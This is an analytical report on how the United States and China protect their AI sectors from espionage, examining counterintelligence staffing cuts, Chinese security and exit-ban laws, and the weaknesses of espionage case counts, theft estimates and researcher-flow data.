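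China's Ministry of Commerce replied to Ellis three days after his remarks. In its Chinese statement (商务部, 2026), the ministry cited the 2014 and 2022 rules and accused Washington of ignoring its own limits. In the English version, carried in Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), it said he had "ripped off the fig leaf" behind which American agencies steal secrets. It also threatened to use China's Counter-Espionage Law. The rule does not protect companies from being targets, so the accusation is not quite right about Ellis's September remarks. It has more force against the 2025 interview in which Axios reported that the CIA's top priority included helping American companies to keep "a decisive technological advantage", which is close to the purpose the rule forbids.

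After the report on the CIA briefings, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that stealing other countries' commercial secrets undermines fair competition, according to Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026). China has also violated that standard, as Xu's conviction for trying to steal GE Aviation's secrets shows. China's charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it does not refute the American accusations.

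Some Americans want to abandon the distinction. David Cohen, a deputy director of the CIA under Obama and Biden, argued for this in *The Case for Economic Espionage*, published in Foreign Affairs in October 2026. *Why should the CIA should spy on companies abroad?* (Ermyas, Kelly and McNamee, 2026) presented his argument on American public radio. Cohen thinks the ban on economic espionage puts the United States at a disadvantage, because national security now depends on private innovation in fields such as AI and quantum computing. He would limit the spying to adversaries such as China and Russia, and share the results only in designated frontier technologies. *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reported his proposal and the objections of Peter Chase, a former American diplomat.

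Cohen's article is modest evidence that the ban has had some effect. A former deputy director would have little reason to campaign against a ban that the CIA was ignoring, although he could not have revealed any secret violations he knew of.

Chase's main worry is corruption. Once a government has stolen secrets to hand out, it must choose who gets them, and companies will lobby to be chosen. The reported briefings already raise that problem, since a start-up competing with OpenAI presumably receives nothing. Chase also asks who would apply for patents in a country known for stealing technology. This argument is less convincing, because patent applications normally become public anyway. It applies better to the confidential material that companies give regulators. A Chinese company would hesitate to show its training methods to an American safety regulator if it thought the CIA might pass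 them to Google.

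## Institutional records: how each state protects its AI sector

Chinese law requires every company and citizen to guard against spies. American law mostly lets private AI companies decide how carefully to guard their secrets, and the agencies that could help them have lost counterintelligence staff since 2025. These facts support the view that China defends its AI sector better, but strict laws and well-staffed agencies don't guarantee that a state keeps spies out, and China has also had serious failures.

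### Half-empty squads at the FBI

A counterintelligence squad is a team in an FBI field office that investigates foreign spying in its area. On 6 October 2026, NPR reported that these squads had 50 to 60 percent of their posts filled in many of the bureau's 56 field offices, according to Raw Story's *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026). Several offices had also halved the number of squads. An office with half as many squads, each staffed at that level, would have little more than a quarter of its former strength.

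NPR relied on five people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously partly because they feared retribution. Outsiders can't check their figures because the bureau does not publish staffing by squad. It is unclear whether the "many" offices include San Francisco, the office that matters most to the frontier AI companies.

FBI leaders made clear that violent crime, gangs and illegal immigration came first, and the heads of field offices responded by moving counterintelligence agents and analysts to that work. They left the posts empty and assigned newcomers elsewhere. The sources did not claim that the bureau's director, Kash Patel, ordered cuts to counterintelligence, but he pushed analysts out of headquarters and into the field, where many counterintelligence analysts ended up working on gangs and violent crime. Losing these analysts made it harder to open new investigations and interpret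 evidence.

More than 1,500 special agents have left the FBI since January 2025. After new hiring, it has about 650 fewer agents than it had then, a net loss of less than 5 percent of the roughly 14,000 agent posts in its budget request. Reassignment probably explains most of the gap, unless the departures were very heavily concentrated in counterintelligence. The Independent, citing data obtained by Senator Mark Warner, reported that nearly a quarter of all agents had to spend at least half their time on immigration enforcement.

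Reassigned agents can return, but they may not be able to resume all of their earlier work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. national security offices, weakened by firings, confront Mideast war* (2026) quotes a former prosecutor whose team had been watching a potentially violent man around the clock until Patel moved the agents to immigration work. Current and former officials told the newspaper that informants usually stop cooperating when their agent leaves, because they trusted the agent rather than the institution.

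The FBI has denied that reassignments weakened it. In March 2026, seven months before NPR's report, its spokesman Ben Williamson said it had "a robust counterintelligence operation" and had made 35 percent more counterintelligence arrests in 2025. In his written testimony to senators in May, *Statement of Kash Patel*, Patel (2026) put the increase at 42 percent but did not explain the difference.

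Either increase would be substantial, but arrests are a poor measure of current capacity. An arrest in 2025 may result from an investigation that began in 2022, so a loss of staff can take years to affect the number of arrests. The cases also vary in importance. Alongside the arrest figure, Patel cited seven Chinese researchers charged with attempting to smuggle biological materials. He also cited the economic espionage conviction of the Google engineer Leon Ding, which a judge threw out three months later.

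Some of the most useful counterintelligence work produces no arrest. The Bulwark recounts that the FBI moved resources to terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, while Chinese espionage was growing fast. By its account, the bureau could not cope until 2002, when a group led by David Szady changed its approach and began blocking or trapping foreign agents in advance. The operation against Yanjun Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer who pursued GE Aviation's secrets, followed that approach, with agents guiding an engineer through months of correspondence. A squad with half its staff can still arrest a man at the airport with stolen files on his laptop, but it will find it much harder to spend months on a suspicious invitation that may lead nowhere.

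In March, the FBI (2026) sent Congress a budget request that lists "Crush Violent Crime" first among four priorities. It seeks an extra $311.7 million for that work and $73.2 million for counterintelligence. Patel told senators that the counterintelligence money would pay for 154 more positions. New positions won't help much if field office heads keep leaving the existing ones empty.

### Prosecutors and coordinators

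An FBI investigation that leads to charges needs prosecutors who know how to handle classified evidence, and the Justice Department has lost many of them. Its counterintelligence and export control section shrank from 45 prosecutors in late 2024 to 27 by the spring of 2026. The department called its staffing constraints "unprecedented" in a submission to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Admits ‘Unprecedented’ National Security Staffing Challenges* (2026). Another office, which prepares requests for intelligence surveillance, was 27 positions short.

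The section's remaining prosecutors are responsible for 88 federal statutes, covering espionage, leaks, sanctions, export controls and the registration of foreign agents, according to the Justice Department's *FY 2027 Performance Budget*. Those statutes cover the open questions about both Alice Huang and the chips sold to Megaspeed, the Singapore company where she was an executive. The section still wins cases. In November 2025 it helped convict Ji Wang of economic espionage for stealing fibre laser technology from his employer to benefit China.

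The section belongs to the National Security Division, whose authorised positions fell from 434 to 321 in two years. Justice Department figures show a request for four more positions in 2027. Bloomberg Government reports that the department is struggling to find lawyers for its existing positions.

The bodies that coordinate counterintelligence have shrunk too. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) is supposed to combine reports from many agencies to identify what foreign services are after, such as Chinese efforts to recruit scientists in a particular industry. It also keeps agencies that run double agents from interfering with one another. Government Executive's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported that the center had gone from five directors to one within a few months, and that officials expected severe budget cuts.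 Only Congress can close the center, though an administration can leave it with very little to do. The House version of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a title on counterintelligence reform.

The same reorganization closed two related centers, one that combined intelligence on cyber threats and one that tracked foreign influence operations. According to the same article, officials told Defense One that some allied services had begun sharing less with the United States, mostly because they no longer knew whom to call. Americans had the same difficulty, and a former official described an acquaintance who tried to reach the FBI about a counterintelligence investigation and was told, "The entire office is out patrolling the streets of Washington, D.C."

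The cuts continued in 2026 at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the NCSC's parent office. In June the acting director removed about 50 people in under a week, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A month later the acting director announced a 30 percent staff reduction, according to *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The 30 percent figure covers the whole office, so it does not show how many NCSC staff left.

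Supporters of these changes can argue that coordination offices attract bureaucracy, and even the critics who spoke to Defense One agreed that some reform would help. But the losses at the FBI and the Justice Department affected investigators and prosecutors. In *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former officials told the House intelligence committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft.

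### Why the contractor rules do not cover AI companies

An American company that builds fighter jets for the Pentagon must follow the National Industrial Security Program's rules for handling classified designs. It needs a government clearance for its premises and must disclose foreign ownership. It must also report suspicious approaches to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency and run a programme to detect insider threats. Employees who handle classified information undergo government background investigations and must report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts.

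These duties apply to classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces by or for it. A training method that a frontier AI company develops with its own money is a trade secret. Officials cannot simply classify it, even though it may matter more to national security than the wiring diagram of a radar.

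Some AI companies also do classified work for the government. The contractor rules then apply to the people, rooms and computers involved in that work, which a company can keep separate from the rest of its business. An engineer training the same company's next commercial model may never have had a government background check. Similarly, the security clearance of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not bring Nvidia's chip designs under the contractor rules.

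Export controls reach a little further into private companies. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign citizen in California, the law treats that as an export to the person's country, and the company may need a licence. The rule covers many details of advanced chipmaking. But it does not require anyone to check whether an employee works for a foreign intelligence service, and it no longer applies once the person becomes a permanent resident.

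The contractor rules do not stop every spy either. Dongfan Chung, the aerospace engineer convicted in 2009, worked for defence contractors for decades. But the rules would probably have helped in Ding's case, since he would have had to report his travel and his dealings with foreign companies. If he had failed to report them, Google would have had a reason to look at his account before a stranger called with a tip.

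### What Chinese law requires

Three Chinese laws cover much of this ground, and foreign accounts often run them together.

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Anyone who obstructs the work can face detention. This duty is narrower than the one described by the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, who claimed that every Chinese citizen must share information with the intelligence services. The difference is large for the many citizens who never receive a request, but it may be small for those who do, because no independent court would protect a refusal.

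The revised **Counter-Espionage Law** took effect in July 2023 and does more to protect companies. Spying now includes obtaining "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, even if they are not classified. Every company is responsible for preventing espionage in its own organisation, including by training its staff. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) can designate organisations as priorities and give them stricter duties, such as supervising people who have left sensitive jobs. Its officers can inspect the phones and computers of suspected spies, and it can stop citizens from leaving the country if their departure might harm national security.

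The revised **State Secrets Law**, in force since May 2024, requires people with access to official secrets, including scientific ones, to get permission to travel abroad. When they leave a post, a "declassification period" restricts where they can work and travel. The revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. The law does not automatically cover a private company's training method, so before 2026 many of China's best AI researchers were outside its travel rules, much as their American counterparts are outside the contractor rules.

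These laws are deliberately vague. An employee at a Chinese AI company cannot easily know which benchmark results or purchasing plans relate to "national interests", so the safe course is to tell foreigners very little. This hinders customers and co-authors as well as spies.

The MSS enforces the laws partly through publicity and rewards. Under rules from June 2022, citizens who report threats to national security can receive a certificate or money. The lowest band pays up to 10,000 yuan. The highest, for exceptional tips, starts at 100,000 yuan, the amount the start-up Rongshu offered Ding for a month's work. Beijing's city authorities had offered up to 500,000 yuan in 2017. A foreign officer who approaches a Chinese engineer has to consider that the engineer could be paid for reporting the meeting. But rewards also attract mistaken and malicious reports, and the ministry does not publish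 how many tips lead to a spy.

In May 2023, Chinese state security officers raided offices of Capvision, a consulting firm that connected clients with paid experts. State television accused the firm of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information from people in defence and advanced technology. The FBI made a similar allegation in 2026 about 13 websites that offered Americans consulting work. Capvision, however, was an established business with ordinary clients, and other consultancies could not be sure which of their own interviews might count as espionage.

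### Who may leave China

Since the start of 2026 Beijing has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported on 28 September, as relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, that the limits had widened. Officials had begun notifying well-known start-up founders and the heads of strategically important AI companies of the restrictions. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need permission to go abroad, even for a short trip. The authorities plan to extend the restrictions to more people.

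Bloomberg's account relies on anonymous sources, and Beijing has not published the list, but the account is consistent with rules that China announced openly. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that regulations in force since 15 September allow exit bans on citizens who endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Violating technology export rules is one ground for a ban, according to *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans Over National & Tech Security Concerns* (Pandey, 2026). Analysts worried about how broadly officials could apply the regulations. The Thai site RYT9 cites a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo that the regulations were aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. It remains unclear how officials will enforce them.

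One reason for the tighter limits was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company. The purchase alarmed officials who feared losing technology and talent, and Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo it. Bloomberg also pointed out that many of China's best AI specialists made their names after ChatGPT appeared, mostly at large technology companies or private start-ups, so controls designed for state laboratories would miss them.

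The travel limits also make recruitment harder for the CIA. It is safer to meet a source at a conference in Singapore or on a family holiday in Italy than in Beijing, and if senior researchers travel less, foreign officers have fewer chances to talk to them.

### Two engineers

Suppose an American engineer at a frontier AI company in San Francisco accepts a senior post at an AI company in Hangzhou. Unless she has held a clearance or worked on controlled technology, no American official has to approve the move. California law voids most agreements not to join a competitor. Her employer can remind her of her confidentiality duty and search its logs for unusual downloads. If her new job involves developing or producing certain advanced chips, she will probably need a Commerce Department licence, because the export rules also restrict what Americans can do for Chinese chipmakers.

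Her first systematic check comes from the Chinese side. The company must obtain a work permit for her, which usually means showing officials her degree, employment history and criminal record. The police then issue a residence permit. If the job involves state secrets, the company must follow a separate official procedure and have her sign a confidentiality agreement, or it may keep her away from that work. State security officers can take an interest in her at any point, and her colleagues know about the reward for reporting a spy.

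Suppose a senior engineer at DeepSeek wants a similar post in California. He may need Beijing's permission just to attend an interview, and a refusal would end his attempt. If he is important enough, his wife may need permission too. A recent graduate probably wouldn't, because the reported limits apply to people who are already prominent.

If he manages to leave China, the American company must sponsor his visa. It has to state on the visa petition whether it needs an export licence to share controlled technology with him. A consular officer can refer his application to Washington for a security review when the work involves sensitive technology. The company will run a background check, although confirming what someone did at a company in Hangzhou is difficult. The federal government does not tell the company whether he is safe to employ, and employment law generally forbids the company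 to reject him simply because he comes from China. After he starts work, the company decides what he can see.

The strictest check on the Chinese engineer therefore comes from his own government. That check helps DeepSeek keep its secrets but gives the company in California little protection, because an engineer whom the MSS wanted to send abroad would have no trouble getting permission. His relatives' need for travel permits also gives officials a way to pressure him later. None of this is evidence against a particular applicant, since many Chinese engineers in California arrived as students years before these limits existed, and an honest researcher can also receive an exit permit.

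The American in Hangzhou is also an unlikely spy, because she would be one of very few Americans in the building and would attract attention from her first day. A CIA officer would probably prefer to recruit a Chinese employee who already works there and whom nobody has reason to watch.

### Does China defend better?

China has more ways than the United States to stop people from taking knowledge with them when they leave. It has a single ministry with police powers, and it can impose duties on private companies without a contract. It extended travel controls to private AI staff within months of deciding that they mattered. There is no publicly confirmed case of a foreign intelligence service infiltrating a Chinese AI company, but this is weak evidence that China's protections work, because China could hide such a case more easily than the United States could.

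Corruption has damaged these defences before. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2020 that Chinese investigators found the CIA had been paying its sources' "promotion fees", the bribes officials needed to rise in the bureaucracy. The sale of jobs helped the CIA get sources into sensitive positions, where they could see more valuable secrets, before China destroyed the network.

Chinese courts have also convicted senior state security officials of corruption. In 2018 a court sentenced Ma Jian, a former vice minister of state security who had overseen counterintelligence, to life in prison for bribery and other crimes. In 2023 another court gave Liu Yanping, who had led the anti-corruption office inside the MSS, a suspended death sentence for bribery. If the charges were true, a foreign service could have bought or blackmailed either man. But corruption charges can conceal a political quarrel, and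 if these were false, the party removed experienced officials for reasons unrelated to their work.

Xi Jinping's purges may have made bribery riskier and so closed off some of the CIA's old methods. The purges also removed experienced people from the security services, as the firings in Washington did from the FBI. An officer who expects punishment for a failure has a reason to hide it from his superiors, which is dangerous in a service that must find its own moles.

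Chinese AI companies have also been careless with their own information, despite strict laws. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing secret access keys and users' chat histories open on the internet. Anthropic later said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed customers' requests, some containing sensitive Chinese material, to its model Claude. China's internet regulator was examining both companies over this in September 2026, according to a Gizmodo report that InternetUA cites.

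China's travel limits protect existing secrets but may drive away people who would produce future ones. Bloomberg's report concludes that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Young specialists who see how successful founders are treated have a good reason to leave before they become founders themselves. American companies could then gain talent without espionage. The size of this effect is still unknown, because officials had only recently begun telling specialists about the family rules when Bloomberg reported them in September.

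Several leading Chinese companies also publish their model weights, so an absence of weight theft would not show that their defences are strong. Outsiders have very little evidence of how often foreign services obtain the information these companies keep secret.

The size of the MSS is a poor guide to its defences. Beijing publishes no figure, and published estimates range from about 100,000 people to 600,000, partly because they may count different things. One may cover the ministry and its provincial departments, while another includes everyone in China who works on intelligence and security. Many of the ministry's employees also spy abroad or watch political dissidents rather than protect AI companies.

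Comparing any of these estimates with the FBI's 37,702 requested positions would also be misleading, because most of the bureau's staff investigate ordinary crime or support those who do, and its budget puts counterintelligence in the same unit as counterterrorism. The staffing figures for 2025 and 2026 are much better evidence of American decline than of a Chinese lead.

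## Counts and surveys: what the numbers can and cannot show

Officials who say that China spies more than the United States usually cite an FBI case total, an estimate of yearly losses or a list of known Chinese operations. These figures reflect what Americans suspected, guessed or published, and China publishes nothing comparable. Data on where AI researchers come from and where they work are more reliable, but they measure an American strength as much as a weakness, because many of the people Chinese recruiters might approach also help keep American companies ahead.

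### FBI case totals

In July 2020 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. Almost half of its nearly 5,000 open counterintelligence investigations involved China (Edwards 2020, *Christopher Wray*). By January 2022 the pace had slowed to one new case every twelve hours (ClearanceJobs 2022). In 2023 Wray spoke of "2,000 or so" investigations across all 56 field offices (The Daily Signal, *‘A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing’*).

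FBI agents can open a preliminary investigation on an allegation that turns out to be false. Wray's totals therefore measure how much suspected spying the FBI was investigating, not how much it had found.

Wray's description of the cases also changed. In February 2020 he counted about 1,000 investigations into attempted theft of American technology, The Independent reported. That June he said that more than 2,000 active investigations led back to the Chinese government, according to Axios (2020). By January 2022 he described the 2,000 cases as being about Beijing "trying to steal our information and technology". Technology-theft cases may have doubled in two years, or Wray may have described all the China-related investigations as technology theft. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) still quoted the 2022 version.

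Wray also said in June 2020 that economic espionage investigations focused on China had increased by about 1,300 percent in a decade. That could mean a rise from 10 cases to 140 or from 100 to 1,400.

One new case every ten to twelve hours is between 730 and 880 a year. Since the number of open cases stayed near 2,000 from 2020 to 2023, the bureau must have closed cases about as fast as it opened them, and an average case lasted between two and three years. By 2023 it had probably closed about 2,000 cases. Far fewer led to public charges. Some of the others may have ended with a warning, a deportation or the recruitment of a double agent, and some may have ended because investigators found that nothing had happened.

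Arrests are a firmer count, because they require probable cause. In September 2026 Wray's successor, Kash Patel, told senators that counterintelligence work had led to more than 130 arrests in the 18 months after President Trump returned to office. Sixty were linked to China, 29 to Russia and 17 to Iran, according to 洪 (2026), in *中國威脅》川普政府上任以來逮捕中國間諜人數增加88%*. The Chinese total was 88 percent higher than in the previous 18 months, which implies about 32 arrests in the earlier period. The article's headline calls the people arrested Chinese spies, but an arrest is only an accusation. The category is also broad, since Patel's May testimony included companies that evade export controls and academics who misuse American grants among hostile foreign actors.

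Sixty arrests in 18 months is 40 a year, or about one for every twenty cases the bureau opened each year under Wray. Arrest counts exclude people the government quietly sends home, and Patel counted 62 removals in the China programme alone in the first months of 2026. Arrest counts also depend on the FBI's priorities and on older investigations, since arrests rose even as the bureau made the cuts to its counterintelligence squads described in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (Lucas, 2026).

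### The $600 billion estimate

American officials often say that intellectual property theft costs the country between $200 billion and $600 billion a year. The usual source is the IP Commission (2017), a private group led by a former director of national intelligence and a former ambassador to China. Its range was $225 billion to $600 billion, and it covered thieves from every country. The commission added together three kinds of loss:

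- counterfeit goods, at $29 billion to $41 billion;
- pirated software, at $18 billion;
- stolen trade secrets, at $180 billion to $540 billion.

Trade secrets therefore account for at least 80 percent of the total. The commission estimated these losses by taking 1 percent and 3 percent of an $18 trillion economy, without counting any thefts. It took the percentages from a 2014 report by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and CREATe, an organisation that promotes intellectual property protection. Passman (2014), who presented the report to a Senate committee, explained that it used fraud, corruption, copyright theft and black markets as stand-ins for trade-secret theft. Companies rarely supply better data because they may not know about a theft or may prefer to keep it quiet.

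*Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* (Ciuriak and Ptashkina, 2021) quotes the economist Stephen Roach, who called the step from such data to a share of the economy "a rather large leap of faith". The paper points out that the 2014 report listed eight proxies and based its range on the four that fell between 1 and 3 percent. The 2014 report also cited research spending, which is about 2.5 percent of American output. At the top of the range, thieves would take more each year than the country spends on research.

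Ciuriak and Ptashkina found that American courts award only about $100 million a year for stolen trade secrets. They also estimated losses by analogy with retail theft. American retailers lose about 1.6 percent of their stock, mostly to shoplifters and dishonest employees. They applied that rate to the $129 billion that foreigners paid to use American intellectual property in 2019, and estimated that about $2 billion a year in secrets leaks abroad, roughly 1 percent of the commission's lower figure.

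That is also a guess, because copying a file leaves the original on the server, so there is no missing stock to count. Licence fees cover only what companies agree to sell, and their most valuable methods may be the ones they refuse to license. The two estimates differ so widely because neither is based on observed thefts.

A report on Australia's losses falls between the two, putting the cost of stolen intellectual property and trade secrets at 2.5 billion Australian dollars in 2023–24. That is about 0.1 percent of the country's output, a tenth of the rate behind the commission's lower figure. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) doubts the method behind the same report's separate estimate for insiders working for foreign governments.

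There is better evidence that stealing technology can help the thief. Ciuriak and Ptashkina describe research which found that East German productivity would have been another 6.3 percentage points behind West Germany's without industrial espionage. But a thief's gain is not the same as the owner's loss. The two economies traded little with each other, so West German companies may have lost few sales.

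Officials have sometimes claimed more than the commission's estimate supports. In 2020 William Evanina, who then ran the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, said that Chinese theft of trade secrets alone cost $300 billion to $600 billion a year. That is close to the commission's figure for all countries and all three kinds of theft combined. The commission's estimate is also almost ten years old and predates the modern AI industry. Even a precise figure for American losses would not show which country loses more, because nobody has published a comparable estimate for China.

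### Lists of known cases

The best-known list of Chinese espionage cases comes from the Washington think tank CSIS. The current version, from 2023, has 224 reported incidents directed at the United States since 2000. An earlier edition, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), had 152. CSIS compiled the list from public information and left out spying on American companies inside China, most smuggling of controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property.

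Of the incidents where CSIS could identify the people involved and their aims, 49 percent directly involved Chinese military or government employees and 41 percent involved private Chinese citizens. Hacking accounted for 46 percent. The aim was commercial technology in just over half and military technology in 29 percent. These breakdowns make the list useful for studying methods.

The total is less informative because an "incident" can be anything from a single engineer with a laptop to a military hacking unit with 115 American victims. Some events also appear twice. Entries for April 2005 and April 2006 describe, in almost the same words, hackers taking information about the space shuttle Discovery from NASA networks, and entries for June 2012 and February 2013 both report attacks on the same 23 gas pipeline companies. The list also states as fact the unproven accusation against the California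 businesswoman who had been an FBI informant.

Sixty-nine percent of the incidents came to light after Xi Jinping took office. CSIS cautions that this could reflect more spying, but also more reporting, since American officials became less reluctant to name China. It also thinks its list misses many cases.

Other counts cover different places and kinds of cases. An analysis in The Diplomat (2018) covered 274 documented cases worldwide. The House Homeland Security Committee counted more than 60 cases in 20 states, including harassment of Chinese dissidents as well as espionage. A headline in The Bradford Era's *House report* (2025) listed those cases alongside "224 espionage incidents in three years". That number matches the CSIS total, which covers more than two decades, so the headline mistakenly raises the rate from about ten incidents a year to about 75.

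CSIS says Chinese spying incidents far outnumber those of any other country, even Russia. That may be true of spying on the United States, but its list leaves out American spying on China, so it cannot show which of the two countries spies more.

### How disclosure distorts the comparison

Suppose the United States and China each run 100 operations against the other. China is better at catching foreign spies but says much less about the ones it catches. (The numbers are invented.)

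| | Chinese operations against America | American operations against China |
|---|---|---|
| Operations run | 100 | 100 |
| Detected by the target | 20 | 40 |
| Made public by the target | 10 | 2 |

In a hypothetical example, the United States and China spy on each other equally, and China catches twice as many spies. A researcher who compiled every published case would find ten Chinese operations and two American ones. Chinese spying would look five times as common, and the researcher might also conclude that the United States was better at catching spies.

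Suppose China and the United States each run 100 operations against the other. If the United States detects 20% of the Chinese operations and publishes half of those, 10 cases become public. If China detects 40% of the American operations and publishes 5% of those, 2 cases become public. The public record would show the same five-to-one ratio if China ran five times as many operations and both countries detected and published equal shares. Nobody outside the two governments knows those shares, so the public record cannot be used to determine which situation is real.

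China's disclosures also leave out details researchers need. For example, state television did not name the country that bought secrets from the technician Huang Yu, so researchers could not count his case as American espionage even if he had worked for the CIA.

Even so, China may well run more operations against American companies than the United States runs against Chinese ones, because China has more technology to catch up on and the American government limits its own collection for commercial use. The case counts would look much the same either way, so the evidence has to come from what each country wants and is allowed to do.

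### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and other threats from China. Its results partly show what happens when a government sets out to find more cases.

The department never defined which prosecutions belonged to the programme. In December 2021 reporters at *MIT Technology Review* built a database from court records and the department's announcements, and found 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Others involved hacking, smuggling or academics who had not disclosed Chinese funding. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, and nearly 90 percent were of Chinese heritage.

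The low conviction rate partly reflects cases that were still open and defendants who were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The academic cases are more informative, because most of those defendants were in the United States and could answer the charges. Prosecutors dropped or lost a number of these cases. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) also reports that many of the department's cases against members of Chinese talent programmes involved universities, but stresses that companies were targets too.

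Counting false statements on grant forms together with thefts of secrets makes espionage look more common than it is. The programme's defenders can still say that disclosure rules matter, since a researcher who hides a second salary paid by a Chinese university also hides a possible conflict of interest.

The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its National Security Division, said that his review had found no racial bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

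In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), the law scholar Andrew Kim looked for bias in 136 prosecutions brought under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, with 187 defendants. People of Chinese heritage made up 17 percent of defendants until 2009 and 52 percent afterwards. About 21 percent of the Chinese defendants were never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for defendants who were not of Asian heritage. Chinese defendants who were convicted received an average sentence of 25 months, compared with 11 months for those not of Asian heritage.

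If prosecutors demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, one might expect cases to fail at similar rates in each group. A higher failure rate among Chinese defendants suggests that prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence, though cases that involve China may be harder to prove for other reasons, such as witnesses overseas. Kim also had to infer ethnicity from names, and his groups were so small that a few cases could change the percentages. Part of the gap in sentences may reflect federal guidelines, which recommend more prison time when a thief sends a secret abroad.

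Kim later extended the study, for a Chinese American organisation called the Committee of 100, to 276 defendants charged up to 2020. The Justice Department had issued press releases for 80 percent of the defendants with Asian names and about half of those with Western names. If prosecutors charged equal numbers of each, about 60 percent of the defendants named in press releases would have Asian names. Lists built from public announcements, such as the CSIS survey, are likely to have some of the same distortion.

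These cases are weak evidence about any individual. The Cato Institute (2021) compared the number of people identified as having committed espionage or related crimes between 1990 and 2019 with the population they came from. The yearly chance of being identified was about 1 in 2.2 million for a foreign-born person in the United States and 1 in 13.1 million for a native-born American. Foreign-born people were about six times as likely to be identified, but at their rate a company with 10,000 foreign-born employees would have, on average, one identified offender every 220 years.

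The count understates the risk to a frontier AI company, because such a company is a much more attractive target than an ordinary workplace and because the count leaves out everyone who was never caught. Cato's definition also fits corporate espionage poorly. The government was the victim in 83 percent of cases, and most of the offences against it were violations of arms-export law. Still, the figures are a good reason not to treat a foreign birthplace as evidence that someone is a spy. CSIS says that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited, though it thinks Chinese citizens are more exposed because many have family in China.

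### What scientists did in response

For *Caught in the crossfire* (PNAS, 2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the China Initiative was ending. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for them.

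Frightened or angry academics may have been more willing to answer the survey, so its percentages could overstate the fear among all academics of Chinese descent. The survey also ran only once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of prosecutions from that of anti-Asian hostility during the pandemic. Academics who think about leaving may still stay, because moving a family and a laboratory is much harder than considering it. Of the respondents, 89 percent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

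The researchers therefore also used the addresses on scientific papers to track actual moves. The number of scientists of Chinese descent who left American institutions rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. About half of them went to mainland China or Hong Kong in 2010, and about two thirds did in 2021. Departures were already increasing before the initiative began, as Chinese universities became richer and better, but they rose faster after 2018. The initiative could plausibly have driven some scientists away, though the figures don't show how many. Any who went to China because of it would have taken knowledge that American counterintelligence was trying to protect.

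### Where AI researchers come from and where they work

The most detailed data on AI researchers come from MacroPolo, a think tank that the Paulson Institute ran until 2024. It studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. It defined each researcher's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree.

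| Share of top researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

China trained far more of these top researchers than the United States did, but the United States employed more of them. At American institutions, 38 percent of them had a first degree from China and 37 percent had one from the United States.

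China's growing share probably owes more to researchers who built their careers at home than to people returning from America. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions. The same year, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time in the United States.

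These figures have weaknesses. Frontier AI companies publish less than they used to, so conference papers miss some of the people who know the most valuable secrets. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, because some graduates of Chinese universities are now American citizens. The MacroPolo data are four years old, and the Carnegie group is small and was already well established in the United States. A student who graduated in 2026 might choose differently, especially if Beijing's new travel limits make it harder to return to China and leave again.

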